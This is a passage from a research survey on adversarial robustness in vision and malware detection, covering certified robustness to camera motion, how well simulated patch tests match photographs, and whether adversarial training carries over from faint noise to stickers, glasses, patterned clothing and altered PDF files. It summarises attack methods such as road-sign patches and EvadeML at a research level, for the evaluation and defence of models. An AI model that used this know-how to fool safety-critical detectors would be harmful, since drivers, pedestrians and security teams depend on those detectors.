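The earlier method needs a scan of the whole room and 1,000 renderings of it per image. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces both requirements by adding random noise to the pixels instead of the camera position, and by dividing the range of movement into steps so small that no pixel can take an unexpected value between them. One version needs only the depth of each point visible from a single position, plus an assumption about the shape of the unseen parts. It certified 40.0% of images for movements of up to 1 cm and 30.0% for up to 2 cm. The earlier method certified 49.1% at 1 cm in this comparison, a figure probably lowered by the use of classifiers that had learned to tolerate pixel noise rather than camera movement. The team did not validate the certificates in the real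 world.

Guarantees that hold with high confidence will occasionally be wrong. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that this is not good enough where safety is at stake, and replaces random sampling with exact bounds on every pixel, again calculated from a dense scan. Exact proofs are so demanding that they cover only tiny camera movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a camera-movement task based on the same simulated rooms, with pictures of 32 by 56 pixels and movements of about 0.01 mm (roughly a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper) or 0.00025°.

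Flat objects such as road signs need no scan. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the fact that two views of a flat surface are related by a single matrix,

H = K (R − t nᵀ ÷ d) K⁻¹

where K describes the lens, R the camera's rotation and t its movement, n the direction in which the surface faces, and d its distance. The defender must know all of these for the original view, and nothing may stand in front of the surface. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula, so a certificate for pure rotation requires no knowledge of the scene. From H, the method calculates upper and lower limits for each pixel over the whole range of movement, and a separate program then tries to prove that the network's answer is the same for all pictures within those limits.

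One of the networks tested tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The verification program certified 16% of images for movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. For standard traffic-sign networks, it certified no images for any of six types of movement, each up to 5° or 1 m. The traffic-sign networks therefore have no guarantee, but these results do not prove that the networks fail. The program ran out of time in 178 checks across the benchmark tests, nearly all of them on larger networks, and the pixel limits also admit pictures that no camera movement could produce.

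| Method | What must be known | Movement | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over camera positions | 3D scan of the whole room | 10 cm in depth | 81.7% |
| Smoothing over pixels | depth from one position, and an assumption about shape | 1 cm in depth | 40.0% |
| Exact proof for a flat scene, runway network | lens, position of the surface | 10 cm | 16% |
| Exact proof for a flat scene, runway network | lens only | 1° | 1% |

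The images and networks differ, so the table does not rank the methods. Other work certifies more of the system over similarly limited ranges. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies that detectors combining a camera with lidar (a laser scanner) still find a vehicle when it turns or moves along the road by a limited amount. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) covers the actions of a camera-guided robot under random camera offsets of up to 1 mm in each direction and 1° around each axis.

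These ranges suit a camera that vibrates or sits slightly crooked in its mount, but they are far too small for a camera on a car approaching a sign. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second moves 46 cm between frames, more than four times the largest movement in the table.

Camera certificates also assume that the objects in the scene are unaltered, and patch certificates apply to only one view at a time. To prove that no small sticker can cause an error at any point as a car approaches a sign, a defender would have to show that the clean sign passes the patch check from every position along the road. Checking the frames of a test drive would not cover the positions between them.

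## Simulated tests checked against photographs

When no certificate covers a threat, evaluators have to try attacks and count how often they work. The most direct method is to print a patch, stick it on an object and photograph it, but each photograph captures only one position and one kind of light. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of patterned T-shirts that confuse self-driving cars, used a simulator instead because real trials would be costly and could endanger pedestrians. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), many earlier papers tested patches mainly on digital images.

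| Test | What the evaluator can vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting the patch onto existing photographs | patch, choice of photograph | the camera cannot move, and the patch may look too bright or too flat |
| Rendering it in a synthetic world | patch, viewpoint, weather, light, traffic | the street and its light are artificial |
| Rendering it in a reconstruction of a real place | patch, viewpoint, lens | the light stays as it was on the day of the photographs |
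| Printing and photographing it | whatever the team has time to set up | few objects and few conditions |

### Streets built in software

Researchers usually run simulated tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. *Talk Proposal* (2019) recommended it for testing attacks because researchers can repeat a scenario under many conditions. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022) presented a tool for cheaply generating large sets of CARLA images that contain attacks. In one example, a pattern on a simulated Tesla made a model label the car as an orange.

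A simulator is best at changing one condition at a time, and it can produce weather that an outdoor test would have to wait for. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) drove a simulated car toward a patch, from 10 m away to 2 m, and tried four settings for each of seven conditions, including rain, fog and the spacing between the car's two cameras.

Simulated tests are weakest at reproducing how the patch looks. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025), CARLA's lighting bleached the patches' colours in daylight scenes. The researchers tried to model the effect, then switched off lighting on the patch so that its colours stayed the same in sun and shade. They also adjusted the design for the remaining colour errors. Against one driving system, the adjusted patch stopped the car in all three repeats,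 while the unadjusted one never did. An evaluator who tried only the unadjusted patch would have wrongly concluded that the system was robust. It is unclear whether the adjusted patch would work in real sunlight.

Some tests that use the CARLA simulator paste adversarial patches onto finished images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that GARD, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, evaluated patches this way. The paper's own tests rendered the patches inside the simulator, where weather and nearby objects affect their appearance. Even then, a simulated street usually has no real counterpart where someone could photograph the same patch for comparison.

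### Patches fitted to 14,651 real signs

In *REAP* (2022, revised 2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues made the first large correction to pasting tests. They worked out how a patch would look on each of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world.

For the geometry, software traced the outline of the sign and found four reference points, which fix the perspective. People checked the results and corrected errors. For the lighting, the software compared the sign's pixels with a clean drawing of the same sign and adjusted the patch to match:

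displayed value = α × designed value + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4 for a sign in shade, a white dot on the patch appears at 0.4 and a black one at 0.1, so the pattern keeps only 30% of its designed contrast.

To check the method, the team photographed 11 signs in four places, each with and without a real patch, which gave 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. Modelling the full perspective made the error in the patch's corners about a third smaller than only shifting and scaling the patch. The typical error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check covered only positions and colours, not whether a detector misses the same signs in the rendered and real pictures, which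 matters most for measuring attacks.

Hingun and colleagues then attacked three detectors, with full access to each. They made one patch for each of 11 types of sign, grouped by shape and size. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or named the wrong type. For comparison, they ran a simpler test like those common in earlier papers, in which they pasted a drawing of each sign at random places on photographs and rotated it by up to 15°. The table gives average attack success over the 11 types.

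| Patch | Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs | Real signs, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 cm | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| 25 × 25 cm | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| 25 × 25 cm | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
| 25 × 51 cm | Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 56.1% | 23.5% |
| 25 × 51 cm | YOLOF | 91.1% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| 25 × 51 cm | DINO | 72.6% | 38.4% | 0.1% |
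| Two of 25 × 51 cm | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

The smallest patch failed on most real signs, even against undefended detectors. But the largest pair of patches worked on more than 80% of them, so the paper's conclusion that patches are less dangerous than people believed depends heavily on patch size. The smallest patch covers about 9% of the face of a 91 cm wide stop sign, and the largest pair covers about 37%. Hingun and colleagues note that earlier stop-sign attacks used patches close to the largest size, which would explain their high success rates.

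*REAP* also says in its conclusion that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended model on less than 28% of signs. That roughly matches the result for DINO with the smallest patch, but the other two detectors failed on about 39%. These averages count each type of sign equally, although more than half of the signs are circular. Weighting by the number of signs would lower the 39.2% for Faster R-CNN to about 32%. The attack success rate against Faster R-CNN ranged from 3.8% on upside-down triangles to 89.1% on small diamonds, and was 27.7% on octagonal stop signs.

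A harder version of the benchmark has 100 types of sign. In it, the smallest patch raised the share of signs that the detectors missed or misread from 4.3% to 15.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 33.7% for YOLOF and from 14.1% to 32.0% for DINO. With the largest pair of patches, the shares were 50.0%, 72.8% and 62.8%, respectively.

### Why a simple test cannot be corrected afterwards

Drawn signs overstate the attack's success by different amounts for different types of sign, so evaluators cannot correct the results by subtracting a fixed error. Against YOLOF, the smallest patch succeeded on 100% of the drawings for seven of the eleven types, but its success rate on real signs of those types ranged from 25% to 89%.

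The simple test can also misrank which signs are easiest to attack. Against Faster R-CNN, large rectangles looked easier to attack than medium ones when drawn (84.8% versus 50.8%), but were harder to attack in the real photographs (10.2% versus 34.0%). A road authority that relied on the drawings to set priorities would have protected the large rectangles before the more vulnerable medium ones.

Results on drawings also depend on the evaluator's settings. Hingun and colleagues report that changing the range of rotation in the design changed the attack success rate by up to 20% to 40% for many signs. Two teams could therefore test the same detector correctly and publish very different numbers.

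### What adversarial training achieved on the benchmark

Adversarial training cut the smallest patch's success rate on real signs to between 0.1% and 12.7%. It did little harm to accuracy on clean signs. In the version with 100 types, the share of clean signs that YOLOF missed rose from 18.5% to 21.0%, while the other two detectors improved. The large patches still succeeded more than half the time against two of the three trained detectors.

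After training, DINO missed 9.4% of clean signs in the version with 100 types, but only 1.8% of signs carrying the smallest patch. The team suspects that the detector did better on patched signs because it overfitted to the patches used in training. It may, for instance, have learned that a patch usually means there is a sign.

Computing a separate patch for each sign, to look for hidden weaknesses, raised the smallest patch's success rate to 16.0% on the trained Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. These figures probably understate what a per-image attacker can do, because each patch got 100 optimisation steps, compared with 1,000 for the shared patches.

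Another test used a patch larger than any sign. It hid the whole face of the sign, but the trained DINO still identified the correct type about a third of the time. The 11 types differ in shape and size, so a detector can often identify the type from the outline alone. With 100 types, where the outline is a weaker clue, the giant patch succeeded 78% of the time. Some of the measured robustness therefore comes from using coarse categories.

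Each photograph in *REAP* shows a sign from one position, so the benchmark can't show how the sign's appearance changes as a car drives towards it. Photographs of printed patches have the same limitation, and researchers can use them to test only the patches they show. Hingun and colleagues make the second objection to APRICOT, an earlier set of about 1,000 such photographs.

### Moving the camera through a reconstructed scene

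AdvScene, the framework that Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, combines real places with a movable camera. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator photographs a clean scene from many positions. Software turns the photographs into a 3D model made of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, a method called Gaussian splatting.
2. The evaluator picks one view, the anchor, and uses existing attack software to design a patch for it.
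3. AdvScene adds the patch to the 3D model. It recolours blobs that already lie on the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. It holds the new blobs close to the surface so that the patch doesn't float in front of the object, and penalises any change to the rest of the scene.
4. It renders the scene from other positions and records where the model makes the intended error.

The views in which the patch succeeds make up its operational envelope. AdvScene describes each view by nine numbers: three for the camera's direction, three for its position around the object, and three for the zoom and the centre of the image. For the large experiments, Yuan and Zhang swept each number through 91 values with three versions of random noise, for a total of 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 pictures per scene.

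Sweeping one number at a time gives nine slices through the envelope, all passing through the anchor view. The slices don't show what happens when the camera is both farther away and off to one side. Testing every combination is infeasible, since even ten values per number would require a billion pictures.

To check the reconstructions, the team made a patch for each of seven objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They printed each patch, attached it to its object and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. They also tested pasting, in which they warped the flat patch to fit each view and laid it over the clean rendering. They ran all the images through one classifier, a vision transformer, and counted an attack as successful only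 if the output was the attacker's chosen label.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
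| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

### A good average made of bad predictions

Yuan and Zhang measure the match by "consistency", which is 100% minus the difference between the simulated and real success rates. Across all photographs, consistency is 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for pasting. A reader might take 93.54% to mean that pasting is nearly accurate.

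Pasting is badly wrong in several rows. Close up and at a steep angle, it predicted success in three out of five photographs, but the real patch worked in about one in 530. Its predictions were also 27 percentage points too high in the row above and 2 to 16 points too low in the other six rows. These errors partly cancel, so the overall error is 6.5 points. The average size of the error, counting each row equally, is 19 points for pasting and 6.3 for the reconstruction. The reconstruction is still clearly better, but its overall error of 0.7 points makes it look more accurate than it is.

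Errors can also cancel within a row, because the table compares rates rather than individual pictures. If a patch worked in half of the photographs and half of the renderings, consistency would be 100% even if the photograph and rendering of each view always disagreed. Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs, so they could have applied a stricter test by reporting how often the photograph and rendering agreed.

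The paper's explanation for why pasting fails at steep angles is that a pasted patch keeps too much of its frontal appearance, whereas a real one loses it when seen from the side. This fits the close photographs, where success falls steadily as the angle grows, but not the row for 1 to 3 m, where steep angles gave the highest real success rate in the table and pasting underestimated it. The rows pool seven objects, and different objects may dominate different rows. Separate results for each object would settle this.

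Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction predicted about 1.7 times the real success rate at both angles, while pasting predicted about half. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object covers so few pixels at this range that small errors in the 3D model or the camera position matter more. They treat only the near and medium distances as reliable. The seven scenes don't check predictions at the much greater distances that matter to a driver.

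*REAP* found that the simple test overstated average attack success in every setting, while Yuan and Zhang's pasting test understated it in most rows. The methods differ in detail, but the results show that pasting doesn't err in a consistent direction, so an evaluator can't assume that a pasted result is an upper bound on physical attack success.

### Envelopes in household and street scenes

Yuan and Zhang then ran AdvScene on 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 street scenes from the driving company Waymo that contained traffic signs. Wherever a hard view alone could confuse the model, they subtracted the failures that occurred without a patch.

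The patches worked most often near the anchor view and usually worked less often as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera around its own axis mattered less because it barely changes the patch's visible shape. Larger patches worked more often but failed in the same kinds of view. Round patches did about as well as square ones.

The envelopes in street scenes were lopsided. A car passes a sign on one side, so moving the camera one way from the anchor slants the sign more or pushes it out of the picture, while moving it the other way may not. Two detectors also had different envelopes for the same signs, although they could look equally vulnerable from the anchor view. These street results are less certain than the household ones. The published sweeps express distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, and all the matched photographs came from the seven small scenes.

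Yuan and Zhang designed each patch from a single view of a book in one scene, and it almost never produced the intended answer on books in other scenes. Xia and colleagues designed each texture on many clips and found that new scenes made little difference to how well it worked. The patches in *REAP*, designed on 50 pictures of each type of sign, also carried over to some extent. How far a patch carries over probably depends on how much variety the attacker designed for, so a test with single-view patches may make a model look safer than it is.

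### Does lighting or geometry matter more?

Hingun and colleagues concluded that lighting affects a patch more than geometry does, while Yuan and Zhang concluded that geometry has the larger effect, but the two teams varied different things.

*REAP* simplified how the test draws the patch. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision under attack, a score out of 100 that counts both missed signs and false detections. A lower score makes the attack look stronger.

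| How the test draws the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| With perspective and lighting | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Shifted and scaled, but not tilted | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| With perspective, but no lighting adjustment | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Leaving out the lighting made the attack look far stronger, because the patch kept all its designed contrast. The tilt mattered little when it was left out. The untilted patch still had the right size and position on the sign, so the comparison does not measure the effect of distance.

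Yuan and Zhang kept the test the same and varied what the attacker prepared for, using EOT (designing the patch over many random transformations). Without EOT, patches hardly worked away from the anchor. Strong random changes of scale, rotation and perspective made the envelope much larger, but even stronger changes brought no consistent gain. Success stayed close to zero in most views when the attacker prepared only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower camera resolution. Penalties for unprintable colours had almost no effect. The reconstructed scenes always kept their original light, so the test could not show any benefit from preparing for other lighting, such as sunset.

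*REAP* reports a small experiment in which the attacker added random colour changes to the design. The share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed barely changed, from 15.4% to between 15.5% and 16.1%. This fits the conclusions that a test needs realistic lighting to avoid overstating an attack, and that random colour changes in the design may do little to help the attacker.

In the simulated aerial tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate varied more with viewing angle than with time of day. It fell from 28.9% almost directly overhead to zero at more than 60° from the vertical, but ranged only from 10.8% to 17.4% between morning, midday and evening.

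### The camera is part of the result

Photographs introduce their own error, because different cameras may record the same patch differently. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) first measured how much less effective patches become when printed. They designed patches for five objects and two detectors using an attack library's default settings, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 for clean objects, 0.66 with digitally pasted patches and 0.90 with printed ones.

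Lowering a detector's confidence hides an object only if the confidence falls below the detection threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches hid two of the ten objects and the printed patches hid none. The default settings probably widened this gap, since nothing in the described design allowed for the printer's colours. Huang and colleagues also write that patches designed only digitally generally stop working in print.

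For each of three cameras, the team then measured how much photographs of three printed patches differed from the original files, and how much two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed from each other. The table gives the average Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Camera | Printed patch and its file | Two shots of an unchanged scene |
|---|---|---|
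| ZED2i stereo camera | 15,552 | 10,066 |
| iPhone 16 | 11,755 | 4,880 |
| YI dash camera | 15,349 | 9,847 |

The phone changed the patches least and was about half as noisy as the others. The sizes of these differences also depend on each picture's pixel count, so they are only a rough guide. In two shots of the same unchanged scene, 78% of pixels already differ, so the paper's figure of 99% between the file and the print is less informative than it sounds.

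The table shows that the recorded patch depends on the camera, but it doesn't show how much the attack's success rate does, because Biton and colleagues did not attack a detector through all three cameras. Their test with the two lenses of the stereo camera gives more direct evidence. They used a projector to shine patches onto objects and improved each pattern according to what the camera recorded. With a single lens, the detector YOLOv3 had a confidence of 0.26 or less for all four objects. When they took the higher score from the two lenses, confidence stayed low for the stop sign, at 0.13, but was 0.50 for the plant, 0.53 for the cup and 0.59 for the model car. An attack that hides an object from one lens may therefore fail on a product with two.

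The same study shows how the detector's own limits can distort an envelope. The detector couldn't find a model car from more than a metre and a half away, even without a patch. Projected patches lowered its confidence by a median of 0.65% at half a metre and 76.5% at a metre and a half. The attack therefore seemed to improve with distance, whereas Yuan and Zhang found that it weakened with distance beyond 3 m. Near the detector's limit, a slight disturbance may be enough to hide the car, so a claim about distance needs photographs taken from the same positions without the patch.

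### What a few printed trials can establish

Most attack papers end with a small physical test. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports two. One used photographs of printed pictures that already contained the patch, which tests the printer and the camera but not how the patch sits on a real surface. The other used printed patches placed in real scenes. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* made its trials easier to repeat by using cardboard cut-outs in place of people and showing patches on screens, where their position, size and tilt could be controlled. However, a screen gives off its own light, and this set-up doesn't test the effects of printing.

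A single success can prove that an attack exists, provided that the model handles the same view correctly without the patch. It says little about how often the attack works, and some ways of counting hide this. *CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, took 20 photographs of each of 10 people for an attack meant to make the system recognise them as someone else. It counted a person as a success if at least one of the 20 photographs worked. If each photograph independently works with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

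1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If each photograph has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. A reported success rate of 90% would need only an 11% chance per photograph. This way of counting suits a palm scanner that allows 20 attempts, but it greatly overstates the risk if the scanner locks after three failures.

Taking more photographs of the same objects doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and Zhang had roughly 2,100 photographs, enough to measure success on their seven objects quite precisely, but for a claim about objects in general the sample size is closer to seven. If a patch design works on four of seven randomly chosen objects, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all objects on which it works runs from 18% to 90%. Researchers also rarely choose objects, distances and light at random. They use what is at hand, often in conditions where they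 expect the attack to work, and taking more photographs doesn't correct for that bias.

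## Whether defences built for one kind of attack hold against another

Most published robustness scores are for norm-bounded changes, which are far easier to test than printed objects. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so only experiments can show whether a model that resists faint noise also resists stickers.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) ran the first such experiments on image classifiers. They tested two leading defences of the time, adversarial training against norm-bounded changes and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. They attacked the defended models with patterned glasses and with stickers on stop signs.

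### Glasses and stickers against models trained on faint noise

The face recogniser distinguished ten people and labelled 98.9% of clean photographs correctly. The attacker had full access to it and could fill a glasses frame, covering 6.5% of the pixels, with any pattern. An attack succeeded if the recogniser gave any wrong name. For adversarial training, the team limited the change to each pixel to 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Training made no progress at a limit of 16, so they also tried starting at 4 and doubling the limit in stages up to 32.

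The most robust of these models, trained at a limit of 8, was right on fewer than 70% of clean photographs, and its accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks. Training in stages preserved more clean accuracy but gave much less robustness. With randomized smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

For the stop signs, the team used LISA-CNN, the small network that Eykholt and colleagues had fooled, and the same sticker positions. Under the strongest attack, the undefended network classified 10 of the 40 test signs correctly (25%). The best adversarially trained version classified 17 correctly (42.5%), only seven more, and the best version with smoothing classified 25 correctly (62.5%).

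Wu and colleagues drew the glasses and stickers onto digital images rather than printing them. They consider this a stronger attack than a physical one, because a physical attacker also has to cope with colour errors and changing views. If so, a defence that survives the simulated stickers should do at least as well against real ones. That inference is fair for a given set of sticker positions if the search for the pattern was thorough, but a real attacker could put the stickers somewhere else. By the same reasoning, real glasses might defeat the two older defences less often than simulated ones did, so those failures are less conclusive.

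### Why the training did not carry over

The defended models may have failed against stickers because they never learned to resist norm-bounded attacks, or because the attacks they learned to resist were too unlike stickers. To find out, the team tested the models against the norm-bounded changes used in training, and the results suggest the second explanation. The face model trained in stages up to a limit of 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy at 8/255 and 36.0% at 16/255, while the undefended model scored 0% at both. The corresponding sign classifier kept 86.8% and 54.0%, compared with 24.7% and 5.1% without a defence.

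The training had therefore worked against the kind of attack it was designed for, and Wu and colleagues blame the failure on the mismatch between that attack and the glasses. The test can't measure how much of the failure the mismatch explains, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a pair of glasses with a limit of 8/255. Changing the training attack gave better evidence.

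### Training on rectangles

Their replacement attack puts one rectangle anywhere in the picture:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the training picture and keep the position where it increases the model's error most.
2. Fill the rectangle with a harmful pattern, computed in many small steps, with large changes to pixel values.
3. Train the model to give the correct answer for the result.

A quicker version tries only the positions where small pixel changes would affect the error most. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face photograph or 5% of a sign.

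Testing rectangle training against glasses and scattered stickers shows whether it works for other shapes. On the 40 stop signs, accuracy under the strongest attack was 90.5% when training used the full search for rectangle positions and 84% when it used the quick search. The training lowered accuracy on clean signs of all types from 98.7% to 92.5% with the full search and 95.8% with the quick one. Rectangle training also did much better than the older defences against the glasses, and it worked against triangles and hearts.

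The team then designed a single patch to use on every face photograph at random positions, and varied its size. The table shows the recogniser's accuracy.

| Defence | No patch | 5% of picture | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Norm-bounded training | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
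| Training on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Training on 70 × 70 rectangles | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

Both older defences made the model easier to fool with small patches than it was with no defence. Rectangle training protected the model until the patch was about one and a half times the size used in training, and by 25% most of that protection was gone. Adversarial training in *REAP* also worked much better against the smallest patches than against the largest.

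### From stickers back to faint noise

Rectangle training gave the face models no useful resistance to norm-bounded changes. Their accuracy was between 0.4% and 3.4% at a limit of 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The undefended model's accuracy at 4/255 was 1.7%. Yet the same kind of rectangle-trained model withstood 97% of attacks that used a patch covering a tenth of the picture. At least for the simulated patches tested, this is a counterexample to the view of Carlini and colleagues that a model that fails within a norm limit will almost certainly also fail under realistic attacks.

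The sign classifiers did benefit somewhat, with accuracy at 8/255 rising from 24.7% to between 39.0% and 46.9%. Wu and colleagues describe rectangle training as "largely unhelpful" against norm-bounded attacks, which fits the results for faces better than those for signs.

### Files that still run and sentences that still read

Outside vision, an attack is realizable if the altered program still runs or the altered text still makes sense. Detectors of malicious files usually work from a list of features, such as which objects a file contains. An attacker can quickly compute a change to that list that fools the detector, but there may be no working file with the changed features.

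*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies four detectors of malicious PDF files. Its main realizable attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real file, and runs each version in a sealed test environment to check that it still does harm. The paper compares training on EvadeML's output with training on easily computed changes to the feature list, where larger changes carried a larger penalty. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

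| Detector | No defence | Trained on feature changes | Same, with essential features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate (file content) | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | no training needed |

Training against simulated attacks worked fully for the detectors that examine a file's content, but left a large gap for those that examine its structure. This was partly because the simulated attacker could delete the malicious script, so some training examples described files that no attacker would have reason to send. Tong and colleagues identified "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. There were only 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 among Hidost's 961. Preventing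 the simulated attacker from changing them closed most or all of the gap.

Training on EvadeML gave the best score only for SL2013, though it reached at least 96% wherever it was needed. The resulting detectors often failed against other attacks. Against MalGAN, which only adds features to a file, most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught nothing, while those trained on feature changes with the conserved features fixed caught everything. Another attack disguised important tags by writing them in a different character code. The content detector trained on EvadeML fell to 30% against it, while the one trained on feature changes stayed at 100%. So training on the most realistic attack available may produce a detector that resists few other attacks.

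*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests in three domains whether hardening a model against unrealistic attacks protects it from realistic ones. For text, the realistic attack swaps words for synonyms and the unrealistic one introduces misspellings. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack keeps the traffic figures consistent with one another, and the unrealistic one is an ordinary norm-bounded attack. For Windows malware, the realistic attack alters working programs. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

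| Task | No defence | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on norm-bounded examples protected fully against realistic attacks for botnets, partly for text and not at all for malware. It would have saved the most time for malware, where a norm-bounded example took 0.002 seconds to compute and a realistic one took 45 seconds.

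### When cheap attacks make useful training data

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for differences between the unrealistic and realistic examples that would explain these results. They compared the direction in which each attack moved an input, using a score where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The score was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. They also measured how far each attack moved the input, as a multiple of the input's distance to the nearest genuine example of the class it was imitating. For malware, the multiple was 0.02 for the norm-bounded attack and 42 for the realistic one.

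The team concludes that training on easily generated examples helps against realistic attacks if those examples go in the same direction as realistic ones, go about as far and change the same features. This can't be the whole explanation. For text, the two kinds of example matched at least as well in distance as they did for botnets, and almost as well in direction, but the training worked far less well. The spread of the examples probably matters too. The synonym examples were more widely scattered than the misspellings (by 39% to 72% for film reviews), so many of them lay in regions that training on misspellings never reached.

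Generating four times as many misspellings or malware examples of the same kind brought no lasting gain. Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that if an attack that takes little computing doesn't help at small scale, more computing won't make it help, though this inference rests on evidence from only two domains.

The same conditions also explain the sticker results. Like a sticker and unlike faint noise, a rectangle makes a strong change to a small area, but it doesn't copy any particular sticker. Trying the rectangle everywhere in the picture also gives the wide coverage that the misspellings lacked.

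### Patches, clothing and a mixture of the two

Attacks on person detectors use patterned clothing as well as flat patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a mixture of faint noise over the whole picture and stronger patches on the objects. They placed each patch at random, divided it into small squares and kept the half of the squares that most affected the detector's error. The table gives average precision (out of 100) for detecting people when the attacker has full access to the trained detector.

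| Detector | Training | Patch | Clothing with a repeating pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | mixture | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | faint noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | mixture | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
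| DN-DETR | faint noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | mixture | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on faint noise helped Faster R-CNN against every attack tested, but it made FCOS much worse against patches and left DN-DETR with no resistance to patterned clothing. The detectors' resistance to noise did not predict these results. Training on the mixture gave the best result in every column, even though the mixture included no patterned clothing.

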